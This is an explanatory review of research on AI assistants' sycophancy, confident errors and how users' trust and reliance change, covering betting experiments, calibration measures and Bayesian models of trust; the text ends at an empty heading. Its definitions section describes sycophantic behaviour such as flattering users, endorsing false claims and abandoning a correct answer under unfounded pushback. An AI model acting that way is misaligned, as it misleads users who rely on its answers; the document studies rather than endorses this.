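# Sycophancy, overconfident errors and user trust in AI assistants

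## Trust, reliance, confidence and sycophancy defined

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft text and give advice in ordinary language. They run on large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text, and their wrong answers can read as fluently as their right ones. Daily users therefore have to decide whether to act on each answer, usually without already knowing the right one. Over time they form a view of when to believe the assistant, and revise it when the assistant fails.

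An AI assistant can sound certain when it is wrong, and it can adjust its answers to what the user seems to want to hear. As a result, some users start rejecting good answers, while others keep accepting bad ones. Most of what researchers know about this comes from experiments in which participants learn immediately whether the assistant was right. Everyday users seldom find this out, or find out late. The researchers come from engineering, psychology and computer science, and they do not always mean the same thing by trust, reliance or calibration.

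### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the assistant will help them when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the user observably does with an answer, whether acting on it or setting it aside. The distinction comes from research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In its account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Many later writers on AI call trust itself a belief, which is still a mental state rather than a behaviour.

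A person can rely on an assistant without trusting it. A traveller might ask one to translate the dosage on a tube of ointment from a language she does not know. It has already mistranslated two menus for her, and she expects this translation to be unreliable too, but she follows it because the pharmacy has closed. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". People can also trust an assistant but not act on that trust alone. A payroll clerk might firmly believe that the assistant writes correct spreadsheet formulas, yet still recompute every one by hand before using it, because a single mistake would affect four hundred payslips.

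Lee and See's account fits both women. In their model, trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and lack of time also affect the decision. They also distinguish three bases for trust: how well a machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A wrong answer is evidence about performance, while flattery might raise doubts about purpose. Most experiments test only performance, that is, whether the assistant helps people get answers right.

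### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting the assistant's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. To measure these, experimenters usually have the participant answer a question alone, then show the assistant's answer, then ask for a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this order in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

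The first answer matters because agreement hides reliance. If the participant picks B, the assistant picks B and the final decision is B, nobody can tell whether the assistant had any influence. For that reason *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human one, and leaves it undefined where the two match. The same restriction gives two fractions:

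$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers the user rejects}}{\text{disagreements in which the assistant is right}}$$

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers the user accepts}}{\text{disagreements in which the assistant is wrong}}$$

Suppose a user's first answer differs from the assistant's on 40 questions. The assistant is right on 25 of them and wrong on 15. The user rejects 10 of the 25 right answers, so under-reliance is 10/25, or 40%. The user accepts 6 of the 15 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 6/15, also 40%. The two rates cover different questions, so one person can score badly on both. Someone who accepts every answer scores 0% for under-reliance and 100% for over-reliance.

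Ten of the 22 reviewed studies use an older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, that also counts the questions on which user and assistant agreed from the start. If the example included 60 such questions, with both parties right on 50 and wrong on 10, and the user kept the shared answer each time, over-reliance would become 16/25, or 64%, and under-reliance 10/75, or about 13%, even though the user's behaviour in the disagreements had not changed. Readers should therefore check the denominator before comparing percentages across papers.

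Ten of the 22 studies report "relative AI reliance" and nine report "relative self-reliance", which count good outcomes rather than bad ones. In the worked example, with two options per question, both are 60%, because the user accepts 15 of the 25 right answers and rejects 9 of the 15 wrong ones. Having more than two options complicates measurement because the user and assistant can disagree and both be wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where the user's first answer was right. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) counts any switch to a wrong answer from the AI, even if the user's first answer was also wrong.

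These fractions are hard to compute outside the laboratory. People often turn to an assistant before they have formed their own answer, and much of what they ask for, such as a cover letter or advice about a quarrel, has no single right answer. They can also keep part of a reply and discard the rest. Researchers developed the measures mostly on tasks with a fixed right answer and a simple choice between accepting and rejecting the assistant's advice, which Raees and Papangelis list among the gaps in the field.

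### Stated confidence and calibration

Stated confidence is how sure the assistant says it is, in numbers ("85%") or in words ("definitely", "I think"). Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If an assistant marks 20 answers as 80% certain and 16 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 12 are right, it is overconfident, and if 19 are right, it is underconfident. An assistant can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate or very useful, for example if it is right half the time and always states 50% confidence.

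Lee and See use "calibration" differently, to mean the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. A user's trust can match an assistant's abilities well even when its stated confidence percentages are inaccurate, provided the user has learned to discount them.

Users meet answers singly, and a single answer falls into one of four combinations. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, set them out for an experiment in which people bet small sums on an AI's answers:

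| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant is sure** | Calibrated | Miscalibrated: a confident error |
| **Assistant is unsure** | Miscalibrated: needless doubt | Calibrated |

A confident error is a wrong answer that the assistant gives with high stated confidence. It may lead the user to act on something false. Needless doubt does less harm, because the user just searches for an answer the assistant has already given.

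The table simplifies by classifying single answers, whereas calibration is a property of a set of answers. A well-calibrated assistant that states 90% confidence will still be wrong one time in ten. Each of those errors belongs in the top right cell, and the user can't distinguish it from an error by an assistant whose percentages are unreliable. Telling the two assistants apart requires a series of answers with known outcomes. An experiment can provide one within minutes, but a person who asks about a boiler one day and a visa months later may never collect one.

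### Sycophancy and its forms

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or giving way to a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea through Cotra's 2021 description of people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, and Perez and colleagues' 2022 observation that language models tend to repeat a user's preferred answer. The definition now in common use, from Sharma and colleagues, is responses that follow the user's beliefs rather than the truth.

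Agreement is sycophantic only when it makes the assistant's accuracy or judgement worse, since there is nothing wrong with agreeing with someone who is right. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, give an arithmetic example. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the assistant agrees, the agreement is sycophantic, but if the user claims the answer is 6, it is genuine. They apply the label only where the model answers a neutrally worded version of the question correctly, which rules out cases where the model would have been wrong anyway. A user can't check this from a single reply and would have to ask again without revealing a view.

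Flattery concerns an assistant's demeanour, which Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, distinguish from its stance. In their example, a user worries about the safety of driverless cars. A complimentary assistant calls the worry thoughtful and praises the user for being responsible, while a neutral one gives information. Either assistant could then lay out the evidence on both sides or adopt the user's opinion.

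Papers disagree about when praise counts as sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues include any exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the accompanying answer is correct. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between getting along with the user and being truthful, which leaves room for a warm tone that doesn't make the answer less truthful. Under the definition above, calling a dull question brilliant is a borderline case, but telling someone that a ruinous business plan is brilliant is clearly sycophancy.

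Researchers study agreement with the user's stated view in more varied ways than any other form of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several: agreeing with false claims, endorsing what a user did in a personal conflict, supporting the user's politics, and failing to question how the user frames a request for advice. Only the false claims can be checked against facts. For the others, a researcher has to choose a comparison, such as an assistant that presents several perspectives and takes no side. Two experiments on "sycophancy" may therefore have varied quite different things.

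Unwarranted concession is giving up a correct answer because the user objected without offering new evidence. For example, the assistant answers that 18 − 12 is 6, the user insists it is 5, and the assistant apologises and changes its answer to 5. If the user had instead pointed out that the exercise reads 18 − 13, changing the answer to 5 would have been a proper correction. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) notes that one approach in the literature classifies sycophancy by whether answers are still correct after a rebuttal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a related test, SYCON Bench, which records how soon a model changes its position and how often it shifts under sustained pressure. A count of changed positions can include proper corrections, because some objections are right.

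### The loop between answers and trust

Trust and reliance affect each other over time. The assistant answers a question with some stated confidence. The user accepts or rejects the answer, may find out whether it was right, and brings a revised level of trust to the next question. Dhuliawala and colleagues formalize this process by making the decision to accept at step *t* depend on the question, the stated confidence and the user's current mental model of the system, Ψ<sub>t</sub>, which the interaction then updates to Ψ<sub>t+1</sub>. In their scheme, rejection also has a downside, because the user has to look elsewhere for an answer.

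In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, users first answer alone, and they see the correct answer after every problem, whatever they decided. In everyday use, people often don't find out the correct answer. For example, someone asks whether a home-office expense is tax-deductible, and the assistant wrongly says yes. If they claim it, they may learn of the mistake from a letter a year later, or never. If the expense was in fact deductible and they ignored the assistant's advice, they pay slightly too much tax and never find out. Users therefore have little chance to learn from this kind of under-reliance.

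Lee and See described a similar asymmetry in operators' trust in machinery. Operators who distrust a controller leave it switched off, so they see little of what it can do and get few reasons to trust it more. Operators who trust it a lot monitor it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

Sycophancy can affect a user's trust before the user learns whether an answer was right. A user who doubts an answer can object, and then judge the answer partly by how the assistant responds. If the user has no outside check, a concession from the assistant may be the closest they come to finding out whether the answer was right, and an unwarranted concession will mislead them.

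An assistant can also act on the user's trust deliberately. Trust repair is anything said or done to restore trust after a failure, such as an apology, an explanation of the mistake or a corrected answer. Trust-adaptive help is the use of explanations, counter-arguments or pauses depending on how much the user currently trusts the assistant, so it requires a running estimate of that trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this kind of help.

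### How researchers measure trust

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask users. Psychologists have built questionnaires for this, including one with twelve items. Srinivasan and Thomason use a single question after each problem: how much, from 0 to 10, does the user trust the AI to help with this task? This rating measures a general belief, so it can miss that a user trusts the assistant on chemistry but not on dates. Researchers also can't tell from a rating what the user will do.

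Bets can serve as a proxy for trust. In the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, decided whether the answer was right or wrong, and bet up to ten cents on that decision. The money gave them a reason to think. The proxy is imperfect because participants bet on their own verdict, so someone who is certain that the AI is wrong should also bet ten cents. A high average bet can therefore mean that people believe the AI, or that they have learned to tell from its stated confidence when not to believe it.

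Switching is measured by the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the user moves to the assistant's answer. In the worked example it is 21 out of 40, or 52.5%. Another user who accepted 21 of the 25 right answers and none of the 15 wrong ones would have the same rate but far better judgement. For numerical estimates, researchers use a finer measure, weight of advice, which records how far a person moves towards the advice. Someone who guesses a price of €200, sees a suggestion of €300 and settles on €250 has moved halfway. Both measures record only behaviour, so they don't show why the person moved.

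In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a paper on research into explainable AI, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) show how easily researchers can confuse these methods. They compare two experiments that were both meant to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's prediction, and the other gave people a survey. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will act on their trust, and that those who observe only behaviour may infer trust that isn't there. Judged by behaviour alone, the traveller with the ointment would seem trusting and the payroll clerk suspicious.

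## What a confident error does to trust

A confident error doesn't lower a user's trust until the user realises it is wrong, because until then it looks like any other confident answer. In most everyday use, nobody reveals the right answer, so users often need to know something about the subject already to spot the error.

### Why users believe confident errors at first

A language model's internal probabilities carry some information about whether its answer is right, but little of it reaches the user. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much is lost in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). In the study, 301 people each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o. These models are now old, so the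 experiment shows how people read a model's prose but provides little evidence about how accurate current models are.

The researchers measured the model's own confidence in two ways. For multiple-choice exam questions, they used the probability the model gave its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the text, not these probabilities.

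To compare people with models, Steyvers and colleagues used the expected calibration error. One sorts *N* judgements into bands of similar confidence, takes the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The error was much larger for people than for the models. With GPT-3.5, participants' estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. On the multiple-choice questions, most misses were overestimates.

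Some of that overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to spread the models' confidence evenly, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of them correctly and PaLM2 50%. Anyone expecting an ordinary mix of questions would have guessed too high. But the selection can't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' normal explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

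Participants seem to have judged answers partly by the length of the explanation. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the barest version stated only the answer and the model's confidence, in nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

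People also responded sensibly to wording. "I am not sure" lowered their confidence and "I am sure" raised it. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers more reliably. Their own final answers to the exam questions did not improve, though, because most of them had no better answer than the assistant's. They accepted the assistant's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, but would have been right in 39% if they had kept its answer.

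Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model would write a confident explanation for an answer to which it assigns a low probability, though the experiment tests neither. The first is that developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

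*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) examined how deliberately persuasive explanations affect trust. Each of the 205 participants rated their trust in 40 answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and a language model had written a plausible case for each of these. In about 65% of trials, participants said they were relying on the explanation, and their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference well within chance. When participants said they were relying on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

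Difficulty had a similar effect. On easy questions people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted the wrong answers slightly more. The most convincing explanations tended to have a neutral tone and to include citations, statistics or equations, so they read much like an expert's. Since Fan and colleagues chose the wrong answers and commissioned the arguments, these results don't measure how often an ordinary assistant argues convincingly for a wrong answer. They do suggest that users are worst at catching a confident error on the questions where they most need help.

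### Five confident errors in a betting game

The most detailed evidence on how people react when they find out an AI was wrong comes from a 2023 betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues. Participants worked through 60 questions, betting 0 to 10 cents on their own verdict about each of the AI's answers. After each bet, the screen showed whether the AI had been right and how much they had won or lost. Sessions took 6.7 minutes on average.

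There was no real AI behind it. A short program decided whether each answer would be right and what confidence to display:

| Kind of question | Chance that the answer is right | Confidence shown if right | Confidence shown if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| Confident error | 0% | – | 70–100% |
| Unsure but right | 100% | 10–40% | – |

The questions were also fake, because participants in a trial with real ones had looked up the answers to win more money. The researchers had ChatGPT write maths and trivia questions that sounded answerable but lacked a key fact. Participants therefore had almost nothing except the stated confidence by which to judge an answer, whereas someone who asks an assistant about her own job can usually also draw on what she knows about the work.

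A control group of 39 people got 60 calibrated questions. Another 30 people got 10 calibrated questions, then 5 confident errors in a row, then 45 more calibrated questions. The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 89% of the time, compared with 5 cents and 78% for the group that had seen confident errors.

Two groups of strangers may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the errors, so the researchers also compared each user with their own earlier bets. They fitted an interrupted time series, which in simplified form is

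$$u_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 \mathbb{1}_{t>15} + \epsilon_t$$

Here *u*<sub>t</sub> is the bet on question *t*, β<sub>1</sub> measures any steady drift, and β<sub>2</sub> is the sudden change after question 15, when the confident errors stopped. The estimate for β<sub>2</sub> was −1.4 cents, a significant drop.

Wrong answers alone did not reduce trust in the control group. About 30% of the answers it saw were wrong, yet its bets went up as the session went on. Those wrong answers came with low confidence, and participants learned to bet against them. The program made every control-group answer with more than 55% confidence right and every answer with less than 45% wrong. Someone who bet "right" from 45% upwards and "wrong" below would have been correct about 91% of the time, so the control group was already close to the best possible score. Confident errors made this way of betting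 less reliable.

The best evidence that the mismatch between confidence and correctness caused the harm comes from a third group of 40 people. They saw five right answers with low confidence instead of the five confident errors. They therefore saw slightly fewer wrong answers than the control group, but still bet significantly less. The effect on bets was smaller than with confident errors, but the effect on earnings was nearly as large. After question 15, the control group gained 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 cents for the group that saw unsure but right answers and 4.0 cents for the group that saw confident errors.

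"Calibrated" is used more loosely here than in the earlier definition. Answers shown with 60% confidence were always right, which strictly makes the simulated AI underconfident. The experimenters consistently paired higher confidence with right answers and lower confidence with wrong ones. The expected calibration error was nearly the same in every group, between 0.28 and 0.30. (The paper prints a percent sign after these figures, but the program's rule gives fractions of about this size.) A developer who checked only the calibration error would have seen no difference between the AI that people learned to use well and the one that cost them money.

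### How many confident errors it takes

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors, with 27 to 39 people in each group. The figures below come from a separate analysis and differ slightly from those in the main comparison, so the two sets shouldn't be mixed. Earnings are counted from question 19, "soon after" means up to question 40, and "later" means the last 20 questions.

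| Confident errors | Jump in bets (β<sub>2</sub>) | Average bet soon after | Average bet later | Correct verdicts soon after | Correct verdicts later | Earned per question | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ | 158¢ |
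| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ | 118¢ |

A single confident error had no significant effect on bets (p = 0.24). The group had only 27 people, and the estimated effect of −0.5 cents fits the pattern in the next rows, so this is weak evidence that one error does no harm. It does count against the idea that one confident mistake destroys a user's trust in an assistant. That matters for everyday use because even a well-calibrated assistant occasionally makes a confident error, but it rarely makes five in a row on unrelated questions.

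Bets fall as the number of confident errors rises to five, then level off. Earnings keep falling because users get worse at judging whether the AI is right. If a user always bets *b* cents and judges correctly with probability *p*, the expected gain per question is *b*(2*p* − 1). With no confident errors, soon after the change, that is 6.6 × 0.84, or about 5.5 cents. At the same accuracy, the nine-error group's smaller bet of 5.6 cents would give 4.7 cents. Lowering accuracy to 72% as well reduces the gain to about 2.5 cents, so most of the lost earnings come from less accurate judgments.

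Later in the session, correct verdicts rose from 72% to 84% among people who had seen nine confident errors, but their average bet barely changed. The groups that saw five and seven errors showed a similar pattern. People apparently relearned when to believe the AI but remained reluctant to bet on it. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the damage as long-term, though the 45 calibrated questions it lasted through took only a few minutes. They suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction, but their single-session experiment didn't test this.

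The experiment also doesn't show what people had lost faith in. They were betting on their own verdicts, so a smaller average bet could mean less faith in the AI or less faith in their own ability to read its percentages. The share of correct verdicts doesn't distinguish users who rejected right answers from users who accepted wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows that confident errors made people worse at using the AI's answers, but not how much of that was under-reliance.

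### From maths to trivia and back

An assistant that gets a sum wrong may still be good at history. To test whether users judge an assistant separately on each subject, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed maths and trivia questions, labelled each one by subject, and put confident errors into only one subject. The errors were in maths for 31 people and in trivia for another 31.

Trust fell on both topics, but more on the one with the errors. Across the two groups, bets dropped by 0.94 cents on that topic and by 0.53 cents on the other, so a bit more than half of the loss in trust carried over. Average bets were 5.0 cents on the topic with the errors and 5.4 cents on the other.

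Whether carrying the distrust over is a mistake depends on the system. If one faulty process produces all the percentages, a run of confident errors in maths is a good reason to doubt the percentages on trivia. In the experiment, that doubt was unwarranted because the trivia answers remained as reliable as before. Real conversations also lack topic labels, so a user whose assistant has botched a question about mortgage interest has to decide whether the error reflects a weakness in maths, in finance or in general. How far her distrust spreads probably depends on what she decides.

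### Early errors, and who notices them

In the betting game, the confident errors always came after ten questions that the AI had handled well. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) varied when the errors came and kept everything else the same. Participants reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with the relevant parts highlighted and a name supposedly supplied by an image classifier. Nineteen of the names were right and 21 were wrong. Half of the participants saw all the right names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first.

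Unlike Dhuliawala and colleagues, these researchers don't mention telling participants the right name. To know whether "brown argus butterfly" was correct, participants had to recognise the butterfly. The classifier showed a name without any percentages, so every mistake appeared as a flat assertion. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the rest had little or no knowledge of it.

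The order made no significant difference for the novices. They rated their trust high throughout and greatly overestimated a classifier that was wrong more than half the time. They saw 21 errors, but most novices would have noticed hardly any.

The people with training reacted strongly, and the order mattered a lot. Those who saw the right names first began with high trust and lowered it as the system made mistakes; 21 of 28 said so in their comments afterwards. Those who saw the wrong names first began with low trust, and it stayed low even through 19 correct identifications in a row. Only 8 of 27 said their trust had gone up, and 11 said they had never trusted the system. One participant noticed the improvement but had already given up on the system because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

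It isn't certain how much of this would last. The order of the errors clearly affected the average of eight trust ratings taken along the way and the final estimates of the classifier's accuracy, but its effect on a longer trust questionnaire at the end just missed significance (p = 0.055). The two sequences are also extreme, since no real product makes all its mistakes in one block. Still, the finding fits the betting game, where good answers after a bad run did little to bring bets back up.

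An entomologist who notices a few mistakes on her first day with an assistant may give up on it and miss the help it could have given her later. A beginner, who can't catch the same mistakes, may go on trusting it.

### What changes when users see the outcome

Nourani and colleagues compared people who could spot errors with people who mostly couldn't. The groups also differ in many other ways, including their interest in beetles. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) instead randomly chose which participants would learn the outcomes.

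The 1,511 participants predicted how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They first judged all the couples without help, then went through them again with an AI's forecasts and could revise their predictions. Some participants learned the real outcome after each couple, and others never did. The AI was a conventional statistical model that classified about 79% of new cases correctly, better than most participants could do.

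Ahn and colleagues call their measure behavioural trust, but it is the weight of advice, which this report treats as a measure of reliance. Overall, seeing the outcomes made people rely on the AI more, which is desirable when the AI is the better forecaster. This tempers the result of the betting game, since learning an assistant's record will often increase reliance on it if the record is mostly good.

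The exception came when the AI's advice had just made someone's prediction worse. Suppose someone puts a couple's chances at 30%, sees the AI predict 80%, moves up to 70%, and then learns that the couple never met again. Ahn and colleagues found that the more a person had followed the AI in a case like this, and the worse its forecast had been compared with their own first guess, the less they relied on it for the next couple. Their next prediction was also less accurate.

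Reliance did not drop among participants who never saw the outcomes. They had received the same bad forecasts and often followed them, but they had no way of knowing the forecasts were bad. The confidence intervals for the two groups don't overlap (−0.298 to −0.086 with outcomes, −0.069 to 0.120 without). This is the clearest evidence among these studies that reliance falls because people discover the error. The analysis was exploratory (not planned in advance), so the result is worth replicating.

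People may also have been blaming the AI for bad luck, since one couple's decision can't show whether a forecast was poor or just unlucky. Participants who saw the outcomes behaved more erratically. They moved away from the AI's advice in 6.6% of cases, compared with 3.2% without outcomes, and went beyond it in 21.3%, compared with 8.5%. Both tended to make the results worse, which helps explain why relying more on the AI improved accuracy only modestly.

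Partial measures, such as showing how the AI reached its forecast, did not reliably change how much people relied on it. Ahn and colleagues cite a related finding by Kahr and colleagues that human-like explanations had no effect on trust by themselves but increased it when the model was highly accurate.

### Streaks of good and bad answers without feedback

Most everyday use resembles the group that never saw the outcomes. Fan and colleagues' study of persuasive wrong answers also describes no feedback, and it showed people 40 answers, 30 of them wrong. If undetected errors reduced trust, the study should have shown a decline.

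Whether an answer was right or wrong made practically no difference to how much participants trusted the next one. They trusted right answers somewhat more than wrong ones, by 0.37 points on the seven-point scale. Average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session.

Fan and colleagues also report much larger changes in trust. Average trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one "detected" wrong answer and close to 2.0 after ten detections in a row. After runs of benign answers, it rose from 4.2 to above 5.8. They conclude that repeated detection gradually erodes trust and that good experiences restore it.

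The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they had spotted an error, but counted a trust rating of 1 to 3 as a detection and a rating of 5 to 7 as a non-detection. Someone who always gives low ratings will therefore produce a long streak of "detections" followed by another low rating, and someone who always gives high ratings will produce a long streak of "non-detections" followed by another high one. The longest streaks will come mainly from these people, so the curve would slope the same way even if no one's trust ever changed.

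Another problem is that the benign "streaks of ten" are almost certainly runs of high ratings, many of them given to wrong answers, rather than runs of right answers. Each participant saw only ten right answers, scattered at random among 40, and the chance that all ten came in a row is about one in 27 million. To separate a change in trust from a habit of rating high or low, a study would have to follow each person's ratings before and after errors that they definitely knew about, as the interrupted time series does for bets.

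Participants also reported their general trust in AI before and after the session, in which they spent an hour or less with an assistant that was wrong three times out of four. At least 62% gave the same answer both times. About 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% moved from "neutral" to "somewhat trust".

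## How users revise their trust after each outcome

In the betting game, people stayed wary long after the AI had stopped making confident errors. Whether they overreacted depends on how much five errors should lower a sensible person's trust, so researchers compare users with a Bayesian benchmark, an imaginary observer who revises an estimate after each outcome exactly as probability theory prescribes.

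### How far an error should lower trust

The benchmark treats trust as an estimate of how often the assistant is right. A user starts with an estimate *p* and holds it with a weight *S*, which works like a number of answers she has already checked. With *p* = 0.8 and *S* = 10, she starts as if she had checked ten answers and found eight of them right. After *c* more right answers (successes) and *f* wrong ones (failures), her estimate becomes

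$$\hat{p} = \frac{Sp + c}{S + c + f}$$

Statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli model. A Bernoulli variable has two possible outcomes, here right and wrong, and a Beta distribution describes the user's uncertainty about how often the assistant is right.

A single failure lowers her estimate from 0.8 to 8/11, or about 0.73, and she needs four successes to get back to 0.8. Five failures lower it to 8/15, or about 0.53, and she then needs 20 successes. If she learns whether one answer a week was correct, she will need almost five months to recover from five errors, even though her updates are reasonable. Slow recovery alone therefore doesn't show that users are irrational.

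A user whose starting estimate is *p* needs *p*/(1 − *p*) successes to undo each failure, whatever the weight *S*. She needs one success if she started at 0.5, four at 0.8 and 19 at 0.95. Trust in a good assistant takes long to restore because the user already expected it to succeed, so each further success raises her estimate only slightly. For the user who started at 0.80, a first success would have raised the estimate only to 0.82.

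The benchmark also assumes that the assistant's accuracy never changes, so an error from last year counts as much as one from this morning. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) point out in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* that such a model can't explain why people give extra weight to the latest outcomes. Hutchinson and colleagues had found this in experiments where students classified ships with an automated aid. In most versions, the aid's accuracy changed without warning, and the students' estimates lagged and never fully caught up.

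A simple alternative is the delta rule, under which a user's belief moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each outcome, so older outcomes gradually lose influence. If that fraction is one eleventh, five failures take the user in the example from 0.8 to about 0.50, but ten successes bring her back. Favouring recent outcomes makes sense with an AI assistant, because the company behind it may replace the model at any time.

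### What people report after each outcome

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how closely people follow the benchmark. In the study, 240 American participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten questions each: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had answered alone, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

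The benchmark requires a value of *S* for each person. Before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. The gap between the two replies should be 1/(*S* + 1), so someone who starts at 80% and replies 82% and 73% has an *S* of about 10. When the replies were inconsistent, the researchers mostly assumed a value.

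People moved their ratings in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the benchmark. The slope of reported changes against benchmark changes was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the benchmark fell by 7 points, ratings typically fell by 3 or 4. In most cases *S* came from people's own forecasts, so people also changed their ratings less than they had said they would.

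The average includes many ratings that did not change at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that 67.3% of ratings stayed the same after the outcome. Only about 5% would have done so if participants had followed the benchmark. Among the ratings that did change, the slope was 0.95, close to the benchmark.

A user's belief can change even when her report doesn't, so this doesn't mean that people ignore two outcomes in three and learn almost perfectly from the rest. A user whose belief rises from 80 to 82 may leave the slider alone because she thinks in round numbers or because the change seems too small to report. Strickland and colleagues cite research by Forsgren and colleagues suggesting that people's reports can move in steps simply because changing an answer takes more effort than leaving it.

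Delayed reporting also distorts the slope among the reports that changed. Suppose a user sees two failures in a row, which take the benchmark from 80 to 73 and then to 67. She leaves her rating at 80 after the first failure and lowers it to 67 after the second. Her belief may have matched the benchmark throughout, but the data contain one report that did not change after an error and another that moved 13 points when the benchmark moved 6. An analysis that keeps only the second report will overstate how strongly she reacts to a single outcome. For this reason, Biswas and colleagues treat the 0.95 as a description of the reports and do not claim that it is people's true rate of learning.

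Some unchanged ratings do seem to hide small changes in belief, since participants were more likely to move their rating when the outcome was further from what they believed. But some participants never moved it in any of the 30 trials, although the outcomes they saw were as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their ratings were still about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 for the rest. Rounding could account for a few points but is unlikely to account for 30. These participants may have learned nothing, or they may have stopped using the slider to report what they believed. Their choices about when to let the AI answer might help show which, but the reanalysis doesn't model beliefs and choices together.

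People's slider ratings of their belief in the AI and their confidence in themselves predicted what they did next. In the original analysis by Biswas and colleagues, ten more points of belief in the AI raised the odds of letting it answer by about a fifth, and ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh. An assistant that tried to estimate a user's trust from a conversation wouldn't have these ratings.

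### What carries over to the next task

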